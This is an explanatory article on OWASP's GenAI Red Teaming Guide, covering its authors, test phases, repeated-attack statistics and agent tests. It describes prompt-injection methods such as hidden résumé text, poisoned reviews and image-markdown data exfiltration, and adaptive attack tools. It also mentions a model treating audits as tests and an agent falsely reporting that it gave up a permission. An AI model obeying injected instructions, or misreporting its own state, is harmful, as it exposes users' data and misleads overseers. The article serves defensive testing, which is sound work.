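# The OWASP GenAI Red Teaming Guide and Its Tests for AI Agents

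## What the guide is and who wrote it

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) is a free document on how to test generative AI systems (those that produce text, images or other content) by attacking them with permission. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is an online community that publishes free articles, tools and methods for securing software. The OWASP Foundation, a US nonprofit founded in 2004, supports the community. Software developers know OWASP mostly for its Top 10 lists of security risks.

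In May 2023 a small group of volunteers started a Top 10 for applications built on language models, and according to OWASP's own history, the work soon outgrew the list. OWASP (2025) renamed the effort the GenAI Security Project in March 2025. The guide had come out two months earlier, so its pages still carry the older name, "OWASP Top 10 for LLM". In September 2026 OWASP (2026) counted more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn. That figure probably reflects interest more than active work, since the project reported a little over 600 contributing experts in March 2025.

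The guide comes from the project's red teaming initiative, which Krishna Sankar and Sandy Dunn proposed in June 2024. In *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation Guidelines Initiative*, Sankar and Dunn (2024) called the testing of generative AI "still a black art", with no settled methods, tests or ways of interpreting the results. They wanted a companion to the Top 10 that explained how to look for the risks it listed.

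### Terms

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. A department store does this when it pays a stranger to try to steal a coat.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that takes in text and produces text, such as a recipe from a list of ingredients. The guide uses the term more loosely. It acknowledges that models for images, audio or actions have other proper names, but calls them all LLMs because the similarities matter more to a tester than the differences. The guide therefore covers image generators, though the tester has to pick techniques that suit the model's inputs and outputs.

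An AI agent is a system in which an LLM decides what steps to take toward a goal and carries them out with software tools. For example, an agent asked to book a dentist appointment can check the user's calendar, find a free slot at the clinic and fill in the booking form.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. A user may type it, or someone may hide it in material that the model reads. For example, a job applicant could add instructions to a résumé in white text on a white background, which a recruiter won't see but the software that ranks applicants will read. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reported that prompt injection still ranked first in OWASP's newest Top 10 for LLM applications.

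A guardrail is a filter, rule or instruction around a model meant to block unwanted input or output, such as a filter that stops a children's homework helper from discussing gambling. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means looking up documents and giving them to the model so that it answers from them. For example, a hotel's chat assistant might retrieve the cancellation policy before telling a guest whether the deposit is refundable. RAG also opens another route for prompt injection, because anyone who can edit the documents can add text to the model's input.

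### Publication, authors and money

OWASP announced the guide on January 22, 2025, though the cover is dated January 23. It has 76 numbered pages. Its Creative Commons BY-SA 4.0 license lets anyone copy, adapt and sell the text, provided they credit the source, say what they changed and release any version they share on the same terms. The last condition matters to any consultancy that turns the guide's checklists into a product.

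The acknowledgments name twenty-seven contributors and four reviewers but don't give their employers. OWASP describes all its research as the work of expert volunteers, many of whom work in the industry. Steve Wilson, a reviewer, is chief AI and product officer at the security company Exabeam. Huang (2024), in *Book Introduction*, listed his posts as chief executive of DistributedApps.ai and co-chair of two AI safety working groups at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The OWASP AI Exchange lists Behnaz Karimi, another contributor, under the consultancy Accenture. The guide names all three companies as "project supporters", firms that lend resources and expertise.

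Some of the people and firms involved in the guide sell AI testing. Ian Webster, a contributor, co-founded Promptfoo, which makes red teaming software. *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), a comparison by Agent Security Index, includes Promptfoo and lists Dreadnode, one of the guide's supporters, as a commercial vendor.

Corporate sponsors, who pay, are a separate group from supporters. The project opened its sponsorship program in November 2024, when OWASP (2024) also released the 2025 edition of the Top 10. According to the guide, sponsors receive recognition but no "special governance considerations". The benefits listed in OWASP's *Become A Sponsor* include a logo in each publication, discounts on event sponsorship and joint webinars. Under OWASP's *Project Governance*, anyone may join a working group and argue their case, but only the board, the core management team and the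 initiative leads can cast binding votes.

A company therefore cannot buy a vote, although its employees can earn one, and Wilson sits on the project's board. This hardly matters for the guide's account of risks, but it matters more where the guide names products. For example, the links at the end of the monitoring appendix include Lakera Guard, a commercial product from a company on the supporters' list. Check Point has since bought that company, as OWASP (2026) noted. OWASP disclaims any endorsement of the sites it links to, so the lists are best used as a starting point for testers looking for tools.

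### How it differs from ordinary security testing

A conventional red team tests whether an outsider can get into a system. The result is pass or fail, such as whether the testers obtained the administrator's credentials. Much of the method carries over to AI. Testers still scout the target, gain initial access, widen it and report their findings, and they still have to check the ordinary software around the model. The guide cites attacks on Microsoft's Copilot, made public at the Black Hat security conference in 2024, that exploited weak search permissions in the surrounding systems and mostly did not target the model.

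The biggest change is that OWASP tells testers to "expand the definition of adversary to include the model itself" and its output. The model need not have bad intentions. In one of the guide's scenarios, a developer asks for help securing an application and gets back code with a hidden backdoor. The developer ships a vulnerability even though no attacker took part in the conversation. A team that only simulates outside attackers would not think to look for it.

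Security testing traditionally protects the operator of a system. The guide adds the safety of its users and the trust they place in it, so bias, abusive language and confident falsehoods all count as findings. As a result, people who know about bias and people who know about backdoors, who often sit in different teams, have to work on the same test. Whether something counts as a finding also depends on what the system is for. Sankar and Dunn had already argued in their proposal that a model that invents things is no good where there is one right answer, but may be just what a marketing department or a drug discovery team wants.

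An LLM can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a single failed attack proves little. If an attack works one time in ten, a single attempt will miss it 90% of the time. Ten independent attempts will all miss it about 35% of the time, and a tester needs 29 to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. The GenAI Red Teaming Guide therefore calls for statistical thresholds and continuing measurement where an older report would have given a pass or a fail. It leaves open the harder problem of how to tell an attacker's damage from the ordinary mistakes of a model that is right only a little over 90% of the time even when it is working well.

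All this stretches the term "red teaming" a long way. Sankar and Dunn acknowledged complaints from people in security about this in 2024, and described the practice as "predominantly a de-risking activity; not pen testing". (Pen testing, or penetration testing, is the methodical search for as many technical holes as possible within a fixed scope.) Their proposal also referred to human testers, whereas the finished guide defines red teaming as a mix of human expertise, automation and AI tools. A client who orders a red team may expect a break-in and receive a bias audit, or the reverse. The contributors rightly recommend that everyone involved agree on the scope and aims before the work begins.

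### A primer, and a quick one

The contributors call the guide a "high-level, introductory primer" and the start of a series of white papers that would cover practical procedures, advanced techniques and detailed scenarios. The blueprint chapter divides testing into four phases (model, implementation, system and runtime). At the start of that chapter, the contributors say they offer "a concise list of techniques rather than fully fleshed-out methodologies", by which they mean ones with more detail and worked examples. They think the list alone might be enough for many organizations.

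The more modest description of the guide is more accurate than the announcement, which promised "actionable steps and testing frameworks". An experienced security tester who is new to AI will learn from the guide what to look for, but someone who has never run a test will need other material to learn how.

The working group also produced the guide quickly. Its planning slides, OWASP's *AI Red Teaming Initiative* (2024), give September 18, 2024 as the starting date. By mid-November the group aimed to publish on March 12, 2025, after a public review ending on January 31. The guide came out on January 22, seven weeks early and nine days before the review was due to end. A colleague who signed as Steve had urged the group to keep the first version "tight, and focused", arguing that plenty of other people were working on the same subject and sooner was better.

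The speed of the work probably explains some editing mistakes. One list of monitoring practices in Appendix C includes the entries on application tracing, on metrics and logs, and on semantic consistency twice. The chapter on best practices refers readers to Appendix D for continuous monitoring, but that material is in Appendix C.

### What followed

The slides are less clear about what the group planned next. A roadmap from November 7, 2024 lists a second version of the guide for July 2025. Another slide in the same deck lists a detailed test scenario for July and doesn't mention a second version. The group also planned to write a testing guide for the Top 10, which is listed for March on one slide and May on another.

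No second version of the guide had appeared by December 2026. In late November 2026, the initiative's page, OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*, still listed only its January 2025 edition. The page also did not list the testing guide for the Top 10 or the GenAI Threat Modeling Guide that the contributors had described as under development.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), dated October 20, is the closest thing to the promised follow-up. OWASP had released a draft for public comment by July 1, when the security vendor NeuralTrust (2026) announced that it had contributed. NeuralTrust says the Manual takes a tester through a whole engagement as a repeatable process, which is roughly what the guide had left to later papers. The vendor has a clear interest here as well, because the draft's appendix includes one of NeuralTrust's own techniques for wearing down a model's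 safety rules.

OWASP numbers the Manual 1.0, does not present it as a new edition of the guide, and has not explained how the two fit together. The guide's four phases cover different layers of the system being tested, while the Manual's eight phases are successive stages of the test, from planning and reconnaissance through exploitation to reporting and remediation. A team can use both by taking each layer through the eight stages. But a claim that a test "followed OWASP" could now refer to either document, so the contract and the report should both give a title and version.

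The table lists the documents that users of the guide are likely to encounter. The first two are from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, because the guide's contributors defer to it on questions of scope. The Agentic Security Initiative (ASI), which writes about threats to AI agents, is part of OWASP's GenAI Security Project. The AI Exchange is a separate OWASP project that began in 2022, according to its *AI Security Overview*. The exact day given for the Top 10 for Agentic Applications comes from an outside reference page titled *OWASP*.

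| Date | Document | Body behind it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | AI Risk Management Framework (AI 100-1) | NIST |
| July 2024 | Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | NIST |
| November 2024 | Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2025 edition | OWASP GenAI Security Project, under its earlier name |
| January 2025 | GenAI Red Teaming Guide, version 1.0 | The same project's red teaming initiative |
| Early 2025; version 1.1, December 2025 | Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations | ASI, OWASP GenAI Security Project |
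| May 2025 | Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide | Cloud Security Alliance and OWASP AI Exchange |
| December 9, 2025 | Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP GenAI Security Project |
| August 2026 | Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2026 edition | OWASP GenAI Security Project |
| October 20, 2026 | GenAI Red Teaming Manual, version 1.0 | OWASP GenAI Security Project |

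## Planning a test, running it and judging the results

The guide's checklist for the model phase alone has 68 items, so few teams can run every test on every system they own. The guide recommends starting where a failure would hurt the business most, which usually means applications that handle sensitive data or trigger business actions. For example, a furniture shop might have a chat assistant that reads product reviews and order records and can issue refunds, and a program that sorts incoming mail by department. It should test the assistant first. The guide adds that internal applications might be less risky than public ones, but this rule is unreliable because an assistant that only staff can use may still read email from anyone.

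The team then writes down its goals. For the shop, these could be seeing another customer's order or obtaining a refund that isn't owed. The GenAI Red Teaming Guide recommends that legal, risk and security staff agree in advance on the metrics, their thresholds, and whom to call if the testers find something serious. Setting thresholds before the test makes it harder to decide afterwards that a 4% failure rate, for example, is acceptable just because that was the result.

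The rules of engagement set out which systems and methods are off limits, how testers handle data, and how to stop the test and undo its effects. The shop has to decide whether a refund obtained by a tester moves real money and whose orders testers may use. The GenAI Red Teaming Guide advises against using real user data without consent and anonymization. Lawyers should also review the checklists, because one item covers controls against child sexual abuse material, and a test that gets past those controls could itself be a crime.

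### The threat model and the testers' access

A threat model is a structured account of what a system consists of, what could go wrong and what to do about it. The contributors build theirs on four questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a short statement of principles from 2020. Here they are with answers for the furniture shop:

- **What are we working on?** A model, a chat window, a store of reviews, an order database and a refund tool.
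- **What can go wrong?** Anyone can write a review, so anyone can put text in front of the model. In one of the contributors' scenarios, a fake review contains a phishing link, and the model repeats the link in its summary.
- **What are we going to do about it?** Check links before showing them, and require a person to approve large refunds.
- **Did we do a good enough job?** Attack the system again once the fixes are in.

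The guide's strategy chapter splits the question about what can go wrong into one about security and one about trustworthiness, and drops the question about whether the job was good enough. Teams should keep the Manifesto's version, because the dropped question commits them to a retest.

OWASP also wants the threat model to cover the social and legal setting. In one test, a red team asked a car manufacturer's Japanese chatbot, in both Japanese and English, about the legal blood alcohol limit. When asked in English, the chatbot gave the law of English-speaking countries, which a diagram of the system's data flows would not have revealed.

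The team must also decide how much the testers will know about the system. In black-box testing, they see only what an outsider sees. In gray-box testing, they have some inside knowledge, such as the assistant's written instructions. In an assumed-breach test, they start with access that an attacker would first have to gain, such as a stolen staff account. The guide favors the last two for systems that are deeply integrated into a business. If testers spend four of their five days guessing the assistant's instructions, the shop learns little about what happens to its refunds. An assumed-breach test measures the damage an intruder could do, but not how hard it is to get in.

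The strategy chapter of the OWASP GenAI Red Teaming Guide tells testers to investigate the model's architecture, including the number of layers and their dimensions, through a programming interface or an interactive playground. Often they can't, because sellers of closed commercial models generally keep these details secret and the interface returns only text. Testers can look them up if the model's weights are published. Most applications can be tested nearly as well without them. Testers do need the exact model version, its instructions and settings, the documents it can read and the tools it can use, all of which the system's owner can provide.

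### The four phases

The **model phase** examines the model by itself, without the application's filters. Testers check whether users can persuade it to ignore its safety training, whether it reveals private data from its training, and whether its advice changes with the user's dialect. They also check where the model came from and whether its files contain malware. The guide lists five deliverables: a report on weaknesses in the model's development, an assessment of its resistance to attack, an evaluation of its built-in defenses, a risk assessment, and an analysis of ethics and bias. A shop that rents its model can test the behavior but depends on the seller's documents for the development history.

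In the **implementation phase**, testers examine the controls around the model, such as its written instructions, filters and document retrieval. They might check whether a request that the filter blocks in English gets through in Portuguese, whether someone can change the assistant's answers by planting a document in its knowledge base, and whether one customer's session can reach another customer's records.

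In the **system phase**, the testers examine the rest of the software. They check whether the application runs code the model has written, whether outside software packages are genuine, and whether an attacker can run up a large bill by flooding the model with work.

The **runtime phase** covers what happens once people and other programs rely on the output. Testers might check whether staff approve the assistant's refunds without reviewing them, whether a made-up fact spreads to other systems, and whether monitoring detects the attack. The guide's agent tests are also part of this phase.

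OWASP lists deliverables only for the model phase, so the client should specify deliverables for the other phases in the contract. For the implementation phase, the client could reasonably ask for a list of the controls and the rate at which testers got past each one. The system phase could produce a conventional vulnerability report that traces each path from the model's output to the damage. The runtime phase could produce an account of which business processes failed and who noticed.

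The checklists are uneven. Rate limits (caps on how many requests a user can send) appear in three of the four, and the implementation list includes "thermal/mechanical prompt attacks" without explaining what they are. The checklists work better as lists to choose from than as forms to fill in, and the guide does invite readers to pick the items that suit them.

### One weakness in two phases

The OWASP GenAI Red Teaming Guide illustrates the value of separate phases with the "image markdown vulnerability", which it doesn't explain. Markdown is a simple notation for formatting text, and a chat window that supports it will load a picture when the model's answer contains a link to one. If an attacker gets the model to write a picture link with private data in its address, the user's browser sends that data to the attacker's server when it loads the picture, without the user clicking on anything.

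In the model phase, testers check whether text hidden in a review can make the model write such a link. If it does so in three attempts out of ten, the risk to the shop is still only theoretical. In the system phase, they check what the application does with the link. If the application removes pictures from unknown addresses, nothing leaks and the finding drops in severity. If it loads them, the shop has a data leak, and the attack succeeds about three times in ten.

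A team that tested only the finished application might see no leak and not know whether the model or the link filter had prevented it. The leak would open the next time a developer loosened the filter. With results from both the model test and the system test, the shop knows it depends on the filter and can add a second defense at the model. The system test also takes less work, because testers can paste in a link they wrote themselves instead of getting the model to produce one each time.

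A team can start one phase before it finishes the previous one. OWASP expects teams to spread the work over the life of the system, checking the model's origin when the company acquires it and attacking the live controls once the system is in service.

### How many attempts are enough

The OWASP GenAI Red Teaming Guide recommends repeating each attack because a model's answers vary. It says a single success may already indicate a vulnerability, and suggests further attempts to see whether it can be reproduced. Its example of a threshold is to flag a prompt that succeeds after 15 attempts. The guide doesn't explain this number, and it leaves guidance on thresholds for its metrics to a future version.

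Fifteen attempts are enough to find attacks that work often, but they can easily miss rarer ones. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, an attack that works 5% of the time has a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%, of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts.

The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on the true success rate when every attempt fails. If the rate were 18%, 15 attempts in a row would fail about 5% of the time, so 15 straight failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate up to about 18%. To rule out a rate of 1% at the same confidence, the testers need 299 attempts without a success. Dividing three by the number of failed attempts gives an approximate limit, which is 20% for 15 attempts and 1% for 300.

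Whether a 1% success rate is low enough depends on how often an attacker can try. If someone sends the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes, the attack will work about ten times.

These calculations apply to one attack repeated against one target. If a team tries 30 different attacks ten times each and none succeeds, the results are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% for each attack. The 300 failures therefore don't show that each attack works less than 1% of the time.

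### When the attacker adapts

A real attacker who fails will usually try something else, so the chance of success changes from one attempt to the next. Testers can therefore infer very little about the next prompt from a long run of failures with one prompt.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave an early measurement of the difference in January 2025, five days before OWASP announced the guide. CAISI used AgentDojo, a testing framework from ETH Zurich with four simulated settings, including an office and a bank. Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task and hid a harmful instruction in the material it had to read. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest existing attack hijacked it 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using only some of the office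 tasks. On the office tasks they had held back, the new attacks succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

CAISI also measured the effect of repeating an attack. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every task had a 57% chance of success each time, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded. The attacks probably succeeded right away on some tasks and hardly ever on others.

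Newer figures show the same pattern. Many of them come from benchmarks by Gray Swan, a security company that collects attacks through public competitions. In one competition, according to CAISI, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covered a Gray Swan test from late 2025, and VentureBeat reported on attacks against its successor, Opus 4.6, in a graphical interface. Other figures come from Anthropic's system cards (safety reports published with a model) for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026). The last column of the table is calculated from the single-attempt rate.

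| Model tested | Source | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If every attempt had the same odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CAISI | 57% | 80% after 25 | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | 38%; 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | VentureBeat | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
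| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |

The tests differ, so the rows don't rank the models. They do show that a tester can't extrapolate from an average over many scenarios, so it is better to report each one separately. The setting matters just as much. Attacks on Opus 4.6 eventually succeeded 78.6% of the time in a graphical interface, but all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, as VentureBeat noted.

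The 1% for Fable 5.1 is very low, but the attacks in that benchmark were fixed in advance. Anthropic also published results for Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer ones. Against Opus 5, with reasoning mode on and the extra filters for injected instructions off, 2.68% of attempts succeeded. A version of Shade with longer and more varied training succeeded in 90.93% of attempts. With the filters on, that version still succeeded in 18.21% of attempts, and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

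Anthropic reasonably considers this test much harsher than real life, since the attacker trained on the same scenarios it was tested on, and real attackers risk detection with each attempt. But both tests used the same model, and the attacker's success rate rose from under 3% to over 90% because the attacker had improved. A test report should therefore describe the attacker as carefully as the target, including which tools the attacker used, how long it had, and whether it could learn from failed attempts.

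### From rates to a report

The guide's two main measures for attacks are the attack success rate, which is the share of hostile inputs that produce the unwanted behavior, and the detection rate, which is the share that the defenses correctly flag. Suppose testers send the furniture shop's assistant 100 attacks, of which four succeed and 30 set off an alarm. The shop needs to know whether the four were among the 30. It also needs to know how often honest customers set off the alarm, because a filter that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. The guide includes the false positive rate, which measures these false alarms, in a separate list of measures.

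Testers should also state whether an attack success rate counts attempts or scenarios, because the same results can give very different rates. In the test with the weaker version of Shade, 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 27 of the 40 scenarios, or about two thirds.

Some of the guide's other metrics only measure how busy the red team is, such as the number of tests per week and the number of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) processed.

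For individual findings, OWASP suggests four severity levels, which organizations can replace with their own:

| Level | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Immediate safety or security risk | Immediate |
| High | Significant ethical or operational impact | Rapid |
| Medium | Notable concern | Planned fix |
| Low | Minor issue | Track it for later |

None of the definitions includes how often an attack works, and severity should depend mainly on the damage. The five tasks in CAISI's repetition test ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The theft rarely succeeded, but CAISI still thought it needed serious attention. The report can give the attack's success rate next to its severity level, along with the test case, evidence, likely impact and recommended fix that the contributors ask for in every finding.

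The same arithmetic applies to retesting after a fix. If an attack worked 5% of the time and the fix did nothing, 15 new attempts would all fail 46% of the time. The team needs 59 attempts, all of them failing, to bring that chance below 5%. These attempts only cover the old attack, so testers should also spend some time looking for a way around the fix.

Automated tools make it practical to repeat a test hundreds of times, but the GenAI Red Teaming Guide warns that passing most of a tool's tests doesn't make a model secure, because it may fail others. Failing them doesn't prove that the model is insecure either, since the tests may have been designed for a different kind of model. Tools also mislabel results, so a person has to review them. Anthropic similarly warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

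### Missing standards and false reassurance

Critics of AI red teaming complain that it has no common method. Rawat (2024) wrote *Attack Atlas* to bridge a gap between academic work on attacks and the practical protection of systems. Developers' own reports are also hard to compare. When VentureBeat compared four companies' safety documents in 2026, Anthropic had tested prompt injection in four settings and gave rates for repeated attempts in some of them. OpenAI had a single score for one setting, Google had published no injection test, and Meta relied on AgentDojo. OpenAI had reported more by August, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Its results distinguished attacks typed into the chat, which rarely worked, from attacks through tools and outside content, which worked more often. NIST has not settled on a common method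 either, and MeriTalk reported that NIST's CAISI was asking companies how they measure the security of their agents.

Even one company's figures can differ between reports. In July, Anthropic reported a 0.56% success rate for Shade against Opus 5 in coding. Its September figure of 2.68% was for the same model with its reasoning mode on, apparently against the same version of Shade. The September rate was probably higher because that test included a safety feature that sent more than half of the requests to an older, weaker model. A tester who records only the product name may not know which model answered.

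The guide only partly answers this criticism. It gives teams a shared vocabulary, a division of the work and the names of the metrics, and its contributors insist on setting thresholds before the test. But they don't fix a number of attempts, a unit for the success rate or a minimum strength for the attacker, so two firms can follow the guide faithfully and produce results that nobody can compare. Clients can solve much of this problem by specifying all three in the contract, along with the model version and the state of the safeguards.

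The other complaint is that a good result can be falsely reassuring. Some models now detect that they are being tested. In November, cheema (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test, and to let this affect a real choice, in 43% of Anthropic's automated behavior audits. cheema objected that Anthropic hadn't estimated how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. The audits tested for misaligned behavior, so the figure may not apply to prompt injection tests. The guide's advice to make test environments resemble real use should help, although none of the four checklists has an item for this problem.

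Willison (2026) raised the more basic objection, commenting on one test, that 6,000 failed attacks don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. If the 6,000 had been independent repetitions of one attack, they would put that attack's success rate below about 0.05%. Willison agreed that model developers had made injection much harder, but still advised against deploying any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage. For the furniture shop, that means capping what the assistant can refund without a person's approval, however well it does in the test.

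## Testing agents and groups of agents

Once the shop's assistant can issue refunds by itself, it is an agent, and a successful attack can cost the shop money. Even so, the OWASP guide devotes only a few pages to agents, probably because its contributors expected a separate document to cover them.

One page covers multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents pass tasks and information to one another. It lists new ways to attack these systems, such as poisoned data that spreads from one model to the next, or an agent that bypasses an access control by going through another agent. The implementation checklist has seven items on agents, tools and plugins, including whether the agent can reach tools it shouldn't and whether anything verifies what a tool returns. In the runtime phase, testers check that the agent stays within its defined capabilities, leaves certain decisions to people, and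 records which input led to each action.

The runtime checks only work if the owner has written down what the agent may do and which decisions people must make. If there is no list, testers should ask for one before they start. Otherwise they will judge the agent by their own idea of its job.

Appendix D is the longest passage and describes twelve agent tasks in about two and a half pages. Each task has a short paragraph on what to test, a few example steps and the deliverables. The OWASP guide refers readers to an unfinished Google Doc titled "Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide" for the details.

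### What became of the unfinished document

The finished version is almost certainly the *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (the CSA guide), which the Cloud Security Alliance and the OWASP AI Exchange published jointly on May 28, 2025. Neither text confirms this, but the two share a title, twelve categories, nearly identical summaries and at least four contributors.

Huang (2025), the lead author, explains that the CSA guide began as internal research at Huang's company, DistributedApps.ai. It built on the Cross Industry Effort on Agentic AI Top Threats, a list Huang had started from work by Vishwas Manral of Precize, another listed supporter of the OWASP guide. Several dozen people later contributed to or reviewed the CSA guide, but its twelve categories still largely reflect how a small group saw the threats in 2024 and early 2025.

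A tester needs both Appendix D and the CSA guide. Appendix D covers what to test but not how. The 62-page CSA guide gives requirements and steps for each task, but it leaves out threat modeling, risk ranking and detailed fixes, so a team that uses it alone may end up with a long list of weaknesses and no agreed way to rank them. For testing models in isolation, the CSA guide refers readers to the OWASP guide. Huang also warns that some of the tests are "emerging practices rather than established standards" and may need tools that developers are still building.

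Unlike OWASP's license, the Alliance's allows only personal, noncommercial use of its guide and forbids changes. A consultancy that wants to sell a checklist should build it from OWASP's Appendix D or ask the Alliance for permission.

### The twelve tasks

Appendix D lists the tasks by number. The table groups them by what they protect and keeps the original numbers. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and the blast radius is how far the damage spreads once an attacker controls one agent or component.

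| Group | Task | What testers check | Evidence they record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 1. Authorization and control hijacking | The agent obeys only authorized people and programs, and stays within its permissions | Commands it wrongly accepted; logs of each breach |
| Authority | 3. Critical system interaction | Machinery and essential software stay within safe limits, whatever the agent orders | Logs of unsafe commands; whether the failsafe worked |
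| Instructions and information | 4. Goal and instruction manipulation | The agent keeps to its task when instructions are ambiguous or change along the way | The assigned goal next to the steps the agent took |
| Instructions and information | 5. Hallucination exploitation | A false statement doesn't turn into a decision | Where the statement arose and which later steps used it |
| Instructions and information | 7. Knowledge base poisoning | False reference material or training data doesn't steer the agent, and the owner can restore a clean copy | Decisions that changed; the result of the restoration |
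| Instructions and information | 8. Memory and context manipulation | Sessions stay separate, and restrictions survive a change of context | Data that crossed between sessions; restrictions the agent lost |
| Supervision and records | 2. Checker-out-of-the-loop | The person or program supervising the agent hears of trouble in time to step in | Share of alerts delivered; delays |
| Supervision and records | 12. Untraceability | Investigators can connect each action to whoever is responsible for it | Gaps in the records |
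| Spread between agents | 9. Multi-agent exploitation | Agents verify one another's identity, messages and authority | Messages and requests that an agent wrongly trusted |
| Spread between agents | 6. Impact chain and blast radius | The damage stays contained when one agent fails | Systems the damage reached; time to containment |
| Resources and suppliers | 10. Resource and service exhaustion | The system slows down safely under load, and spending has a limit | Stress-test logs; costs; when the limits took effect |
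| Resources and suppliers | 11. Supply chain and dependency attacks | The owner detects altered components before they reach the live agent | Components altered; the stage at which someone noticed |

The categories overlap. A false note in a shared memory could fall under tasks 7, 8 and 9, so a tally of findings by category may include the same fault three times. It is better to report the fault once and list every task it falls under.

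### Permissions that outlast the task

An agent often needs extra rights for a short time. The shop's agent might have to open a customer's full payment record to settle a dispute, and it should lose that access when the case closes. Huang recommends testing whether the agent can use temporary rights for unrelated work, and checking afterwards that it no longer has them. Testers also check that the agent can connect only to the network addresses its task requires.

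Testers then follow the agent through a series of tasks, because it may inherit a new role at each step without giving up the old one. Each role can be harmless by itself, but an agent that can both register suppliers and approve invoices could pay a supplier that doesn't exist.

The best evidence of an agent's permissions is a list from the access control system, taken before, during and after the task. Asking the agent isn't enough, since it can report that it has given up a permission it still has.

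The CSA guide recommends using simulation to test agents that control machinery. Testers check whether the system blocks commands that would exceed a safe speed or pressure, and whether every connected part reaches a safe state after a failure. They also measure delays, because a correct order to stop may arrive too late if it must pass through several agents.

### False information and memory

An agent's knowledge base is the reference material it consults, such as the shop's returns policy. Its memory is what it keeps from earlier work, such as a note that a customer's sofa arrived damaged. Both can mislead the agent, but the memory usually changes much more often and may contain text from customers.

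In Huang's memory tests, testers enter made-up private data in one session and check whether it turns up in another session or in a different application that uses the same agent. They also check whether the system clears the data when the session ends, whether a false entry affects later sessions, and whether the agent recognizes a suspicious series of actions spread over several days.

Other tests check whether an agent loses information it was given. A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so a long job may push out earlier material, including a rule such as "never refund more than $200." Testers compare the agent's behavior before and after a reset or a heavy load. A limit set in the payment software would still apply after either one, which is a good reason to put it there.

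Some agents share memory by design, so finding one agent's data in another's session does not prove a leak. Testers should instead check which agents can write to the memory, whether each entry is labeled with its author, and whether the agent that reads an entry verifies it before acting on it.

The hallucination and goal tasks also test how errors develop over several steps. In the hallucination task, testers feed a false output from one step into the next and see whether anything catches it. In the goal task, they look for gradual drift, where each new instruction seems reasonable but the last one contradicts the original assignment. The final answer alone would not show either problem, so testers need to save the intermediate steps.

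### Supervision and records

The CSA guide allows the checker to be a person or a program. Testers measure how many alerts arrive and how long they take, and check whether they contain enough information to act on. They also check what the system does when nobody answers. Huang adds a test of whether repeated false alarms make the monitoring less sensitive to real ones.

To test traceability, testers pick an action and try to trace it back to the user, service or organization responsible. This becomes difficult when the agent's tools start other tools. Huang calls traceability the most complex capability to test because tools and actions vary too much for one general method. The logs must also be complete without exposing customers' private data, and a log that leaks card numbers counts as a separate finding.

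OWASP also wants the logs to include the reasoning behind each decision. This is useful for finding out what went wrong, but Huang acknowledges that an agent's reasoning can remain opaque. The agent's inputs and tool calls are therefore stronger evidence than its explanation for those calls.

### Groups of agents

The CSA guide lists ten multi-agent tests, although the tenth is really a method of using AI agents to detect attacks. Three of the others concern identity and trust. Testers check whether outsiders can read or change messages between agents, whether agents keep trusting another agent that has started to misbehave, and whether one agent can impersonate another or work with another to make a false result look confirmed.

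Two more tests concern authority. One looks for a "confused deputy", an agent that uses its own rights to do something for another agent that lacks them. For example, an agent that answers delivery questions may have no access to payments, but it can ask the refund agent to pay. The refund agent should check whether the request is properly authorized. The other checks whether agents keep to their roles when the group is organized in different ways.

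Testers also look for agents that wait for one another forever or send the same task back and forth until the system runs out of resources. The monitoring test checks whether anyone can connect events across several agents, even if each event looks harmless in its own agent's log.

The remaining test concerns the orchestrator, the agent that divides a job among other agents and uses their replies to plan the next step. If it accepts a corrupted reply, it may give bad instructions to every agent it manages. Testers find out where the replies go, such as into the orchestrator's memory or plan, and whether anything checks their content, format and source. Checking the source alone isn't enough, because a genuine agent can send a corrupted reply. The evidence should include the orchestrator's plan before and after the reply, and any tools it then used.

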